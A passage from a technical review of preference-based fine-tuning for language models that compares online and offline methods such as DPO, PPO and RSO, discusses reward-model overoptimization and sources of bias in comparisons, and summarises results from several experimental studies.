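Gold scores rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The average gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for PPO, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 and returns to zero when it is 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10).

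Two of their findings affect how to count labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, so an experiment below that threshold can't show that one way of collecting data is better than another. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

An experimenter can use this design to compare online and offline training by having the gold model label new responses during training in one arm and the same number of responses from π0 in the other. Labels cost almost nothing, so the budgets can match exactly. Gao and colleagues did not run this comparison, but they used the PPO formula to estimate its outcome. If each of k rounds starts a fresh curve and covers an equal share of the distance d, the final score is b·d·log k higher than after a single round. Going from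 three rounds to nine would then add as much as going from one to three. The estimate assumes a and b stay the same in every round.

The design also has limits. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, whereas labels sampled from a Bradley-Terry model often favor the lower-scoring response when the two scores are close. Two human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75% of comparisons, so a project using human labels would need more of them than these noise-free experiments suggest. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so their mistakes may be more alike than a proxy's and a person's. Finally, the design can't detect any gap between the gold model's preferences and what people want.

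In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the design with newer models. Their gold model is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300,000 pairs, some with clean labels and some with Bradley-Terry noise. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the experimenter allows. This formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

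The logarithm arises in their proof because a dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M responses, and a policy can't reliably pick good responses that nobody has compared. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards. If nothing learned on one of the 1,000 prompts carries over to the others, p = 0.001, so 300,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 6.4, and 30,000 support about 4.1. Optimizing past these limits brings no gain and risks harm.

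The proof requires that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. Online training violates this condition, because earlier labels influence which responses the model writes next. The ceiling therefore applies only to offline training, and an online learner could in principle exceed it.

### Comparing methods at equal KL

To draw a reward-KL curve, an experimenter saves the model at several points in training, or trains several models with different values of β. The experimenter then samples responses from each model to prompts not in the training data and plots the average gold score against the estimated KL divergence. To compare two methods, the experimenter plots both curves on the same axes.

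Comparing only the final models can mislead, because the method that scores higher on the KL-regularized objective can depend on β. Suppose one method reaches a reward of 0.8 at a KL divergence of 2, and another reaches 1.0 at a divergence of 8. They score 0.6 and 0.2 at β = 0.1, but 0.76 and 0.84 at β = 0.02. At equal KL divergence the penalties are equal, so the method with the higher reward is better for every β. A full curve of reward against KL divergence also shows how a method does at each β, because its best point is where the curve's slope equals β.

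This reading assumes that a method's curve does not depend on the β used in training. Gao and colleagues found this for PPO: runs with different KL penalties fell on the same gold-reward curve, and a heavier penalty acted like stopping earlier. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. The result also means that readers can infer little from a paper's reported β about how far the model moved, unless training ran until it converged.

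Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard two different algorithms have optimized. PPO moves much further in KL than best-of-n does, partly because a model can change in ways unrelated to reward. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, PPO reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. Equal-KL comparisons can still be used to test the theory, because its objective penalizes all movement away from π0, useful or not. A developer who cares only about the quality of the final model has more reason to compare peak scores. Studies that report both equal-KL comparisons and peak scores are the easiest to interpret.

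*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the overoptimization curve to DPO and similar methods. These have no proxy reward model, so GPT-4 win rates replaced gold reward. The PPO formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Simulations in which the assumptions hold

In a small simulated problem, the true reward is known, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and a computer can calculate the target policy. If a prediction failed there, neither the optimizer nor the judge could be the cause.

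Zhao and colleagues ran such a test of the online advantage. Each prompt was a random vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, each of five responses had a random vector of length 5, and the reward was the inner product of the two, so it lay between −5 and 5. The reference policy chose among the five responses at random. One learner used all its labels on pairs from the reference policy. The other used their two-stage method, with half the labels in each stage. Over ten repetitions, the two-stage learner had much lower suboptimality with the same number of labels. This is a fairly demanding test because offline training should do well when no policy can choose any response more than five times as often as the reference policy does. They also varied β and saw a strong effect on the number of labels needed, but they don't report how the gap between the two learners changed with it.

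Wu and colleagues compared only online learners in their simulations, where greedy sampling nearly matched optimism. Prompts and responses were random vectors in five dimensions, and the results are averages over five runs. The optimistic learners added a bonus of 0.3 or 0.5 times an estimate of uncertainty. In a further test, the greedy learner converged at β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, all well above the values common in practice.

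*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a doctoral dissertation (Agnihotri, 2025), comes closer to testing the prediction about β. Its chapter on bandits, which are simulated problems of this kind, compares DPO and IPO with an algorithm that starts from offline preferences and then learns online. Online learning was necessary for the best results when the target policy was far from the reference policy. Lowering β also moves the target policy away from the reference policy, so the result agrees with the direction of the prediction. But the online learner also used a different algorithm, posterior sampling, which acts on reward estimates drawn at random from those that fit the data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data.

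Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues retrained a policy on shuffled data from an online run, replaced the true labels with a proxy's, or varied the number of rounds, so their simulations do not test the remaining predictions. Evidence on those predictions has to come mainly from language models, where the assumptions hold only roughly.

### What can distort a comparison

Several features of an experiment can create or hide a gap between online and offline training, even when the labels contain the same information.

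- Unequal tuning. If a researcher tries ten configurations of one method and reports the best, chance alone puts that result about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average. With three configurations the boost is about 0.8. A new online method compared with an offline baseline at default settings gains from this.
- Choosing checkpoints by gold reward. This picks out the top of each reward-KL curve and hides whatever decline follows. Real developers can't do it without buying more human labels, and those labels rarely appear in the stated budget. It favours methods whose quality varies most during training.
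- Judges that favour long answers. Whichever method lengthens its answers more gets the credit. Correcting for length in the training objective is not a full remedy: in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, it changed the curve but did not stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse.
- Unequal compute. Online training has to generate responses throughout, so two runs with equal labels can differ greatly in cost. Equal labels are the right condition for testing the bounds. A developer choosing a method would also want to know what the offline run could have achieved with the same computing budget, for instance with a larger reward model.
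- A label source shared by training and evaluation. In the gold-reward-model design this is deliberate, since the gold model defines the truth. When an AI judge both labels the training pairs and grades the final models, a method can score well by learning that judge's quirks. Online training is more exposed to this, because the judge keeps labelling the model's newest responses, including any that exploit its weaknesses. A second judge or a panel of people can show whether the gain is real.

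## Does collecting preferences during training beat using the same number of labels up front?

The first prediction is that an online run should end closer to the target policy than an offline run with the same number of true labels, because its labels go to responses that the target policy is likely to write. An experiment tests this only if both runs get equal numbers of labels from the same source. Otherwise the online run may do better simply because it has more data. This could easily happen, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that new comparisons improve a proxy while extra passes over old ones do not.

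Only two of the comparisons below use the same number of labels for online and offline training. Xiong and colleagues tested their own theory with a gold reward model and matched the label counts exactly. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave every method the same annotation budget.

The remaining studies are better known, and several report larger gains. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to judge each new pair during training. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) trains models to solve math problems and gets its labels by checking the final answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) ran on-policy DPO alongside their proofs. *RLHF Workflow* compares iterative DPO with ordinary DPO on a chat model.

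| Study | Starting model | Label source | Offline labels | Online labels | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, main test | Open-LLaMA, 3B | UltraRM, a 13B gold reward model | 77,000 | 25,000 offline, then 52,000 new | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemma, 2B | A small reward model | About 10,000 per task | About 10,000 per task | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues, summaries | Pythia, 1.4B | A 6.9B reward model | One round's worth | Five rounds' worth | No |
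| Kim and colleagues, chat | Llama 3, 8B | An 8B reward model | A fixed set, used three times | Three rounds' worth | No |
| Guo and colleagues | PaLM 2-XS | People offline, PaLM 2-L online | An existing dataset | 128 per training step | No |
| *RLHF Workflow* | Llama 3, 8B | A proxy reward model | Not given in the main text | 60,000 prompts, one pair each | Unclear |
| Xiong, Shi and colleagues | Four models, 7B to 9B | Answer checking | No matching run | 15,000 to 20,000 per round, three rounds | No |

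### The 77,000-label experiment

Xiong and colleagues started from Open-LLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, a collection of conversations between people and an assistant. UltraRM, a reward model built on Llama 2, served as the gold model. To make the offline dataset, they generated two responses to each prompt with a fine-tuned copy of Open-LLaMA and used UltraRM to label the preferred one. After filtering, 77,000 pairs remained for training. They set β to 0.1 for every method.

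The offline learners used all 77,000 pairs. The hybrid learner began with 25,000 and collected the other 52,000 labels on new responses over three rounds. In each new pair, one response came from the current policy and the other from π0, as in Theorem 2. The hybrid run therefore did no explicit exploration and relied on the initial 25,000 pairs to cover the target policy well enough.

The table gives the average gold reward on 5,000 held-out helpfulness prompts and on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a different dataset. The win rates are against the offline DPO model. RSO and multi-step RSO also used only the 77,000 offline labels.

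| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward, UltraFeedback prompts | Win rate, gold model | Win rate, GPT-4 | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.27 | −0.21 | | | |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50% | 50% | 241 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 54% | 53% | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 63% | 57% | 240 |
| Hybrid | 2.67 | 2.46 | 67% | 65% | 263 |

With the same number of labels, the hybrid model scored 0.52 higher than offline DPO. Offline DPO had gained 1.88 over fine-tuning, so collecting two thirds of the labels online made the total gain about 28% larger. The hybrid model's advantage was larger, 0.75, on the UltraFeedback prompts, which neither run had trained on.

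A badly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the gap. Xiong and colleagues found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was usually not the best, and that quality could peak after two or three passes over the data. They therefore picked the DPO checkpoint by its gold reward, which a real developer could not do without collecting more labels.

They also plotted reward-KL curves for each round of the hybrid run, measuring the model every 400 training steps. Each round's curve lay above the previous one, so at equal KL divergence the later rounds had higher gold reward. The lead over offline DPO also held at every sampling temperature they tried. (Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are.)

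The average answer length grew during the hybrid run, from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third. UltraRM somewhat favors long answers, so Xiong and colleagues accept that length may account for part of the gain. Length can't account for all of it, because RSO produced the longest answers of any method and scored only slightly above DPO, while multi-step RSO produced answers as long as DPO's and scored 0.44 higher.

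The GPT-4 comparisons provide an outside check, but they cover only 100 prompts. On the helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the hybrid model's answer 42 times and DPO's 13 times, with 45 ties. Two equally good models would almost never produce such a lopsided result. Multi-step RSO beat DPO 37 to 24, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. GPT-4 never compared the hybrid model with multi-step RSO directly, and with only 100 prompts, the difference between their scores against DPO could be due to chance.

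The GPT-4 result on UltraFeedback prompts is unreliable. The main results give the hybrid model a score of 59%, but the detailed counts are 25 wins, 21 losses and 54 ties, which gives 52%. RSO has identical counts, so one row is probably a copying error.

### How much of the gain came from new labels?

RSO (rejection sampling optimization) first fits a proxy reward model r̂ to the offline labels. It then tries to draw responses from the policy that would be optimal for that proxy, π0·exp(r̂/β)/Z, uses the proxy to label them, and runs DPO on the result. To draw these responses, it samples from π0 and keeps each sample with probability exp(−(R − r̂)/β), where R is the highest reward any response to that prompt could get, so it rarely keeps responses with low scores.

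RSO rejects almost every response when β is small. Xiong and colleagues give an example in which typical responses score one unit of reward below the best, and at β = 0.1 RSO keeps about one response in 22,000. In practice, developers fix the number of candidates in advance, so the distribution of the responses they keep may be far from the one they wanted.

Multi-step RSO lowers β in stages. It first trains a policy for a large β, for which π0 is already a good source of samples, then samples from that policy to train one for a slightly smaller β, and so on. In the same example, using eleven equal steps raises the acceptance rate to about 40% at each step. The procedure uses no new true labels.

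Multi-step RSO reached a gold reward of 2.59, against 2.67 for the hybrid run. Using the same offline labels as DPO, it achieved 0.44 of the hybrid run's 0.52 gain over offline DPO, or about 85%. On the UltraFeedback prompts it achieved 93% of the gain. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a hybrid learner beats offline DPO with the same number of labels. It gives much weaker support to the theory's explanation, that new true labels supply information the old ones lacked, because better use of the old labels produced most of the improvement.

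The remaining 0.08 is a rough estimate of what the new labels added. Xiong and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it could be noise. It could also be too low, because the hybrid learner ran plain DPO. Also fitting a reward model to its 77,000 labels might have improved its results, but they didn't try this. They consider proxy labels a second choice to new labels from people. Multi-step RSO is close to what Tang and colleagues call online training, in which new responses get labels from a fixed proxy.

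### A smaller test with repeated runs

Xu and colleagues studied how to spread a fixed annotation budget over training. They used Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, and giving harmless answers, with prompts for the last two taken from Anthropic's datasets. A DeBERTa reward model, much smaller than UltraRM, labelled the preferences in place of human annotators and also scored the final models. Their batch sizes and step counts imply that every method used about 10,000 labelled pairs per task.

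In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the pairs before training, while in the on-policy runs the current model wrote a new batch at every step. Both used the starting model as the reference policy and β = 0.1, so they had the same target policy. Xu and colleagues tried three losses and repeated every run with three random seeds. The third loss, SLiC, is a hinge loss, which stops pushing the winner and loser apart once the gap is wide enough. The table shows how often each model's answer outscored a human-written one, first for offline and then for on-policy training.

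| Loss | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.0% → 77.2% | 82.2% → 90.6% | 77.5% → 96.9% |
| IPO | 68.5% → 83.7% | 81.6% → 94.5% | 90.1% → 94.5% |
| SLiC | 74.0% → 82.6% | 83.6% → 90.3% | 95.1% → 91.8% |

On-policy training scored higher in eight of the nine comparisons, and its average advantage over all nine was 8.6 percentage points. The exception was SLiC on harmlessness, where it scored 3.3 points lower. That difference may mean very little, because the on-policy runs there had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between seeds and the offline score was already 95%. Offline results usually varied more. For IPO on helpfulness, the standard deviation was 10.6 points offline and 1.2 on-policy, which suggests that on-policy training also makes a very poor run less likely.

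This experiment is the cleanest published support for the prediction, since the label counts, label source and reference policy all match and the runs are repeated. But Xu and colleagues report win rates rather than reward-KL curves, so the on-policy models may have moved further from the starting model, which the theory penalizes and win rates don't measure. The experiment also can't separate the effect of new labels from that of better training dynamics, because no run used a proxy fitted to the offline pairs.

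The paper's own method, BPO, also changes the reference. It penalizes distance from the version of the model that generated the current data, rather than from the starting model. With a new batch at every step, BPO with the DPO loss scored 89.5% on summaries, well above ordinary on-policy DPO. With only two annotation phases, it scored 80.2% on summaries and 89.1% on helpfulness, compared with 72.0% and 82.2% for offline DPO.

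Xu and colleagues see the two-phase result as encouraging for developers who hire human annotators, since one extra phase is easy to arrange. The result is harder to interpret as a test of the theory. Kim and colleagues' result on updating the reference every round implies that two phases at β = 0.1 would aim at the target policy for β = 0.05. Xu and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 throughout, so some of BPO's lead may come from an effectively weaker penalty. They did test another explanation, that the updated reference helps because it is a better model, and found that ordinary on-policy DPO with a well-trained model as its fixed reference still did worse than BPO.

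Neither equal-label experiment varied the total number of labels, so neither tests whether the online advantage grows with more labels. Comparing the two studies can't answer this either, because their models, tasks and measurement scales all differ.

### More labels for the online run

Kim and colleagues' first experiment trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at β = 0.1. In each of five rounds, the current model generated two summaries of every post, a larger Pythia reward model chose between them, and DPO ran on the new pairs. The off-policy baseline trained on the first round's pairs for five epochs, or complete passes. Over five runs, the on-policy model improved every round in both reward and win rate, as judged by GPT-5 mini. The off-policy model levelled off early and got worse after its first epoch.

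The two runs had equal amounts of training, but the on-policy run had five times as many labels. A fair test of the prediction would have sampled five batches from the starting model and labelled them all. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from newer responses and how much from having more of them.

Their second experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The labels came from ArmoRM, a reward model of the same size, and β was 0.05. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which a GPT-4 model judges whether an answer is better than one from GPT-4. Its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

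| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Off-policy DPO, three epochs | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |

If the off-policy run again reused the first round's pairs, the two methods had equal labels only at the end of round 1, when on-policy DPO was behind. That isn't evidence against the prediction either, because the off-policy model had trained three times as long by then. In raw win rate, on-policy DPO needed a third round of labels to move clearly ahead. Its final lead of about four points is also not large, since sampling error alone is nearly two points for each model on the 805-prompt test. On the academic benchmarks, the methods were close, with off-policy DPO slightly ahead on a science test and a truthfulness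 test.

Kim and colleagues also tested methods that learn from the reward model's numerical scores. One of them, REBEL, uses the previous round's model as its reference, and they had predicted that it would eventually degrade because the effective KL penalty keeps shrinking. Its length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% in round 3 and fell to 42.9% in round 5. A corrected version, which subtracts the reward the model has already absorbed, improved in every round and reached 44.1%. REBEL's decline is consistent with the prediction, but a drop of 0.9 points could be chance.

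In their ICML 2026 abstract, Kim and colleagues say their experiments confirm that on-policy methods beat off-policy ones and gain steadily over rounds. The results do show this, but they don't test the sample-complexity separation that the theory proves, because that separation concerns how many labels each method needs.

Guo and colleagues' experiments have a similar imbalance on a much larger scale. They trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of a Google model from 2023, on the same three tasks as Xu and colleagues. Offline DPO learned from existing human labels. At each step, online DPO sampled two responses to each of 128 prompts, and PaLM 2-L, the largest version, picked the better one, which adds up to 256,000 labels every 2,000 steps.

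On summaries, online DPO overtook offline DPO only after about 4,000 steps, when it had used roughly half a million labels. Offline DPO had begun to overfit its fixed dataset at around step 3,500. Overfitting doesn't fully explain online DPO's advantage, because online DPO also won when Guo and colleagues had human raters compare the best checkpoint of each method. The raters preferred online DPO's summary 64% of the time and offline DPO's 8%, and the rest were ties. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpfulness, and 60% and 4% for harmlessness. Online versions of IPO and SLiC beat their offline versions by similar or wider margins on summaries. Online DPO wrote longer answers, but it also scored higher on quality than offline DPO among answers of similar length.

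These are some of the largest online gains in the literature, and the human evaluation is a strength. But the online run had more labels and a different label source, so the experiment doesn't show whether the choice of responses to label caused the gain.

### Chat and mathematics models

Xiong and colleagues also scaled up their method to a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral. This time they used best-of-8 sampling for exploration and UltraRM as the label source, over three rounds. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in every round and reached 24.2%. Its raw win rate was 30.5%, so the judge's bias toward longer answers added about six points. The baseline was Zephyr, an offline DPO model with the same starting point. *RLHF Workflow* reports a length-controlled win rate of 13.1% for it. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback's original labels, so the two models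 differ in both the number and source of their labels. A later version of the iterative model reached 34.8%, with a stronger reward model, more heavily filtered prompts and additional prompts from GPT-4.

*RLHF Workflow* applies the same approach to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each of three rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the proxy picked the best and worst of the 16 to form a pair. This produced about 60,000 training pairs, but the proxy scored 960,000 responses, which reveals far more about its preferences than 60,000 random comparisons would.

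| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 10.2% | 5.6% | |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% | |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3% | 29.1% | 656 |
| Iterative DPO with a length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1% | 382 |
| Iterative DPO with UltraRM labels | 20.7% | 24.3% | 745 |

Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests, also judged by a GPT-4 model. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by about nine points on AlpacaEval and seven on Arena-Hard. That gain is fragile, as the last two rows show. When the training rewards penalized length, the model improved greatly on AlpacaEval but lost its whole advantage on Arena-Hard, which has no length correction. When UltraRM replaced the proxy, three rounds of iterative DPO did slightly worse than offline DPO on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. The label source affected the result as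 much as the choice between online and offline training. On tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the iterative and offline models differed by less than two points.

Preference labels are more reliable in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer. Xiong, Shi and colleagues let their models write Python code and read its output over up to six turns before answering. In each round, the models made 30 attempts at each of 20,000 problems, and each training pair matched a correct attempt with an incorrect one. They trained with a masked version of DPO, which ignores the text returned by the Python interpreter because the model did not write it.

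Gemma 1.1 with 7 billion parameters started at 77.5% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, and reached 81.5%, 82.5% and 83.9% after successive rounds. On MATH, a harder test, it went from 46.1% to 49.1%, 49.7% and 51.2%. Three other models also improved. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, started highest and gained least, rising 2.2 points to 86.3% on GSM8K and 3.5 points to 54.5% on MATH.

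The first round was in effect offline DPO, since all its responses came from models trained before any preference learning. It produced about 60% of the total gain on both tests. The other two rounds added 2.4 points on GSM8K and 2.1 on MATH, but they also used two more batches of labels. Xiong, Shi and colleagues did not train an offline model on three batches from the starting model, so their results can't show whether later responses were more useful than earlier ones. The starting model solved 92.5% of the training problems at least once in 30 attempts. With coverage that good, theory would predict only a modest advantage for online training.

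### Results that go the other way

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly repeat the finding that online training wins. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier work found much stronger results with iterative DPO than with standard offline DPO, and Kim and colleagues' new experiments also favor online training. The exceptions are narrower. *Bridging Offline and Online* also describes an experiment with semi-online DPO, which collects data in rounds. It could beat fully on-policy DPO, which uses fresher data, when the reference model was updated more often.

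Xiong, Shi and colleagues repeated the three rounds with the starting model as a fixed reference, the version that matches the KL-regularized objective. Gemma 1.1 ended at 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH. It had done better after a single round with the same reference and a third of the data, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

They suggest that updating the reference works better because it effectively removes the KL penalty, and diverse answers matter little in mathematics. This may explain why the updated version did better, but not why extra online labels seemed to make the model worse when the reference was fixed. The differences from round one, 1.6 and 1.1 points, are each about one standard error, so they may be noise. The study also reports only accuracy, while the bounds concern accuracy minus a KL penalty. Still, the fixed-reference run follows the theoretical algorithm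 most closely, and it showed no gain from the later rounds.

The clearest case of online training losing comes from Guo and colleagues, who repeated the summarization experiment with smaller, weaker versions of PaLM 2 as the annotator. They compared each online model with the same offline DPO model, using Gemini Pro, a different Google model, as the evaluator.

| Annotator for online DPO | Win rate against offline DPO | Win rate against the starting model |
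|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 36% | 82% |
| PaLM 2-S | 47% | 87% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82% | 95% |

With the two smaller annotators, online DPO did worse than offline DPO despite having far more labels. Random mistakes could not easily explain this, because enough labels make up for them. But a weak annotator also makes systematic mistakes, which more labels don't correct because they only bring the model closer to the annotator's preferences. The offline model had fewer labels, but they came from people. Human raters saw a smaller difference than Gemini Pro did. Their average quality score was 3.41 out of 5 for the online model with the PaLM 2-XS annotator and 3.46 for the offline model.

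The result also depends on the task and the model. In a helpfulness experiment that trained the larger PaLM 2-S, online DPO beat offline DPO 59% of the time, even though its annotator, PaLM 2-XS, was weaker than the model being trained.

Guo and colleagues also compared two online DPO runs that differed only in how they used PaLM 2-L's preferences. In one, PaLM 2-L judged every new pair. The other used a reward model that had learned from PaLM 2-L's labels before training and stayed fixed. Gemini Pro preferred responses from the run with the fixed reward model less than 30% of the time. PaLM 2-L supplied many more labels in the first run than the reward model had learned from, so this comparison is also unequal, but it suggests that a fixed reward model can be a poor substitute for the labeler it learned from.

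## Does online training still win when it collects no new preference labels?

In the 77,000-label experiment, multi-step RSO recovered most of the hybrid learner's lead over offline DPO without new labels from the gold model. That result is hard to explain with the theory, because in the bounds proxy labels leave the error in the reward estimate unchanged. The fourth prediction is therefore that online training with proxy labels will match offline training, and that true quality will then decline if the online run optimizes the proxy too hard.

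Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, for idealized models, online training without new preference labels only ties with DPO. The proof uses the fact behind DPO, that a reward and its optimal policy imply the same preference probabilities. If every reward the reward model could learn corresponds to a policy the language model could learn, and vice versa, then fitting the reward model and running DPO solve the same maximum-likelihood problem, and reinforcement learning on the best reward recovers DPO's policy. This holds however many comparisons there are and however well they cover the possible responses. It requires that the two classes match, that the language model can represent DPO's best policy, and that training finds the exact optimum. If proxy labels from the reward model help in practice, at least one of these conditions has failed.

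### Equal-KL comparisons on four datasets

Tang and colleagues tested this in May 2024 with summarization data from OpenAI, helpfulness and harmlessness data from Anthropic, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. For each dataset they trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel every pair. In the offline arm, a 770-million-parameter T5 policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online arm, a proxy of the same size trained on the same pairs and then picked the better of two new responses at every step. The proxy takes both responses as input and estimates the probability that one is better, whereas a reward model scores each response alone.

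Both arms used the IPO loss and the same starting model, which had already been trained on the winning and losing responses in all four datasets. Each online run took 4,000 steps of 32 pairs, for a total of 128,000 proxy labels. Online training used β = 0.1 and a fixed learning rate throughout. For offline training, Tang and colleagues tried three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, and pooled the results. If anything, this wider search favours the offline arm, although the online setting came from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarization data.

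They then plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model. The gold model picked the winners, and the opponent was a policy trained online against the gold model. At equal KL divergence, online training generally won more often, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Both online and offline training eventually over-optimized, and the proxy's accuracy on the online policy's responses fell as training went on.

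The comparison used IPO, whose target, unlike DPO's, changes when training moves online, so that change could explain some of the gap. Tang and colleagues expect their findings to hold for DPO because the two losses gave similar reward-KL curves in earlier work, but they did not rerun the comparison with DPO.

### Accuracy, loss function and model size

They then tested several possible causes, including that the proxy ranks responses more accurately than the offline policy. A policy can be used to rank two responses by which has gained more probability relative to π0. The proxies agreed with the gold model on about 70 to 90% of training pairs, while the offline policies peaked near 70%. The proxies were also more accurate on responses from the online run.

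Among the offline policies, however, accuracy had little connection with response quality. Online policies classified the offline pairs with slightly below 50% accuracy and still produced better responses. Tang and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone cannot explain the gap. This holds for the policy's accuracy, but the plots do not vary the proxy's accuracy, so they don't show whether the online arm won because its labels came from a more accurate judge.

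Tang and colleagues next tested whether the contrastive loss explained online training's lead. This loss trains the model to lower the probability of the losing response as well as raise that of the winner. They replaced it with Best-of-2, which only raises the winner's probability. Online training kept its lead except on Chatbot Arena, where online and offline training did about equally well.

Tang and colleagues also increased the policy to 3 and 11 billion parameters while keeping the 770-million-parameter proxy. Larger policies reached higher peak performance at a similar KL divergence. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly on two of the three tasks they examined, and the result on the third, Chatbot Arena, was unclear. The trend is rough because they cut the batch size and the number of steps for the larger models to save computation. We can't tell from it whether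 the gap would vanish for the much larger models of 2026.

### PPO against DPO on the same preferences

Most developers who used proxy rewards in 2024 ran PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind *BPO*, compared PPO with DPO. They used Anthropic's dialogue data and started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also ran iterative DPO with labels from a learned reward model. They scored the results with an OpenAssistant reward model that none of the methods had trained on.

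| Method | OpenAssistant reward |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.532 |
| Offline DPO | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO, proxy labels | 0.678 |
| PPO, basic version | 0.706 |
| PPO, improved version | 0.718 |

Iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between offline DPO and the better PPO run. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to offline DPO's by 42% to 30%, with the rest tied. It preferred PPO's answers to iterative DPO's by 36% to 28%.

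The same group got a more lopsided result on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels both helpfulness and safety. After general instruction training, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. DPO rose to 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the dataset, and to 95.8% when they also dropped every pair whose two answers had the same safety label. That last DPO model scored 2.86 points below the dataset's official model on helpfulness, while PPO scored 1.69 above it. Four rounds of iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. Proxy labels helped a great deal with safety, but iterative DPO and PPO, which both used them, produced quite different models.

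Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter descendant of Llama 2, and trained it with each method on five preference datasets of at most 60,908 pairs each. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and ran PPO on the same prompts. They evaluated the resulting models on eleven benchmarks. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, in points, for the categories where the two methods differed most.

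| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of all six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic dialogue | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |

PPO had the higher average in every comparison, by 0.7 points overall (p < 0.05 in a paired t-test). This gain is small compared with those in Tang and colleagues' plots. Ivison and colleagues report an average safety gain of 2.3 points, but all of it comes from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers often preferred toxic answers. Without that dataset, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO. Coding was the only category in which PPO did better on all five datasets, and truthfulness was lower with PPO on four of them. On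 AlpacaEval 2, which measures chat quality, PPO's average advantage was 3.4 points, much larger than its overall gain.

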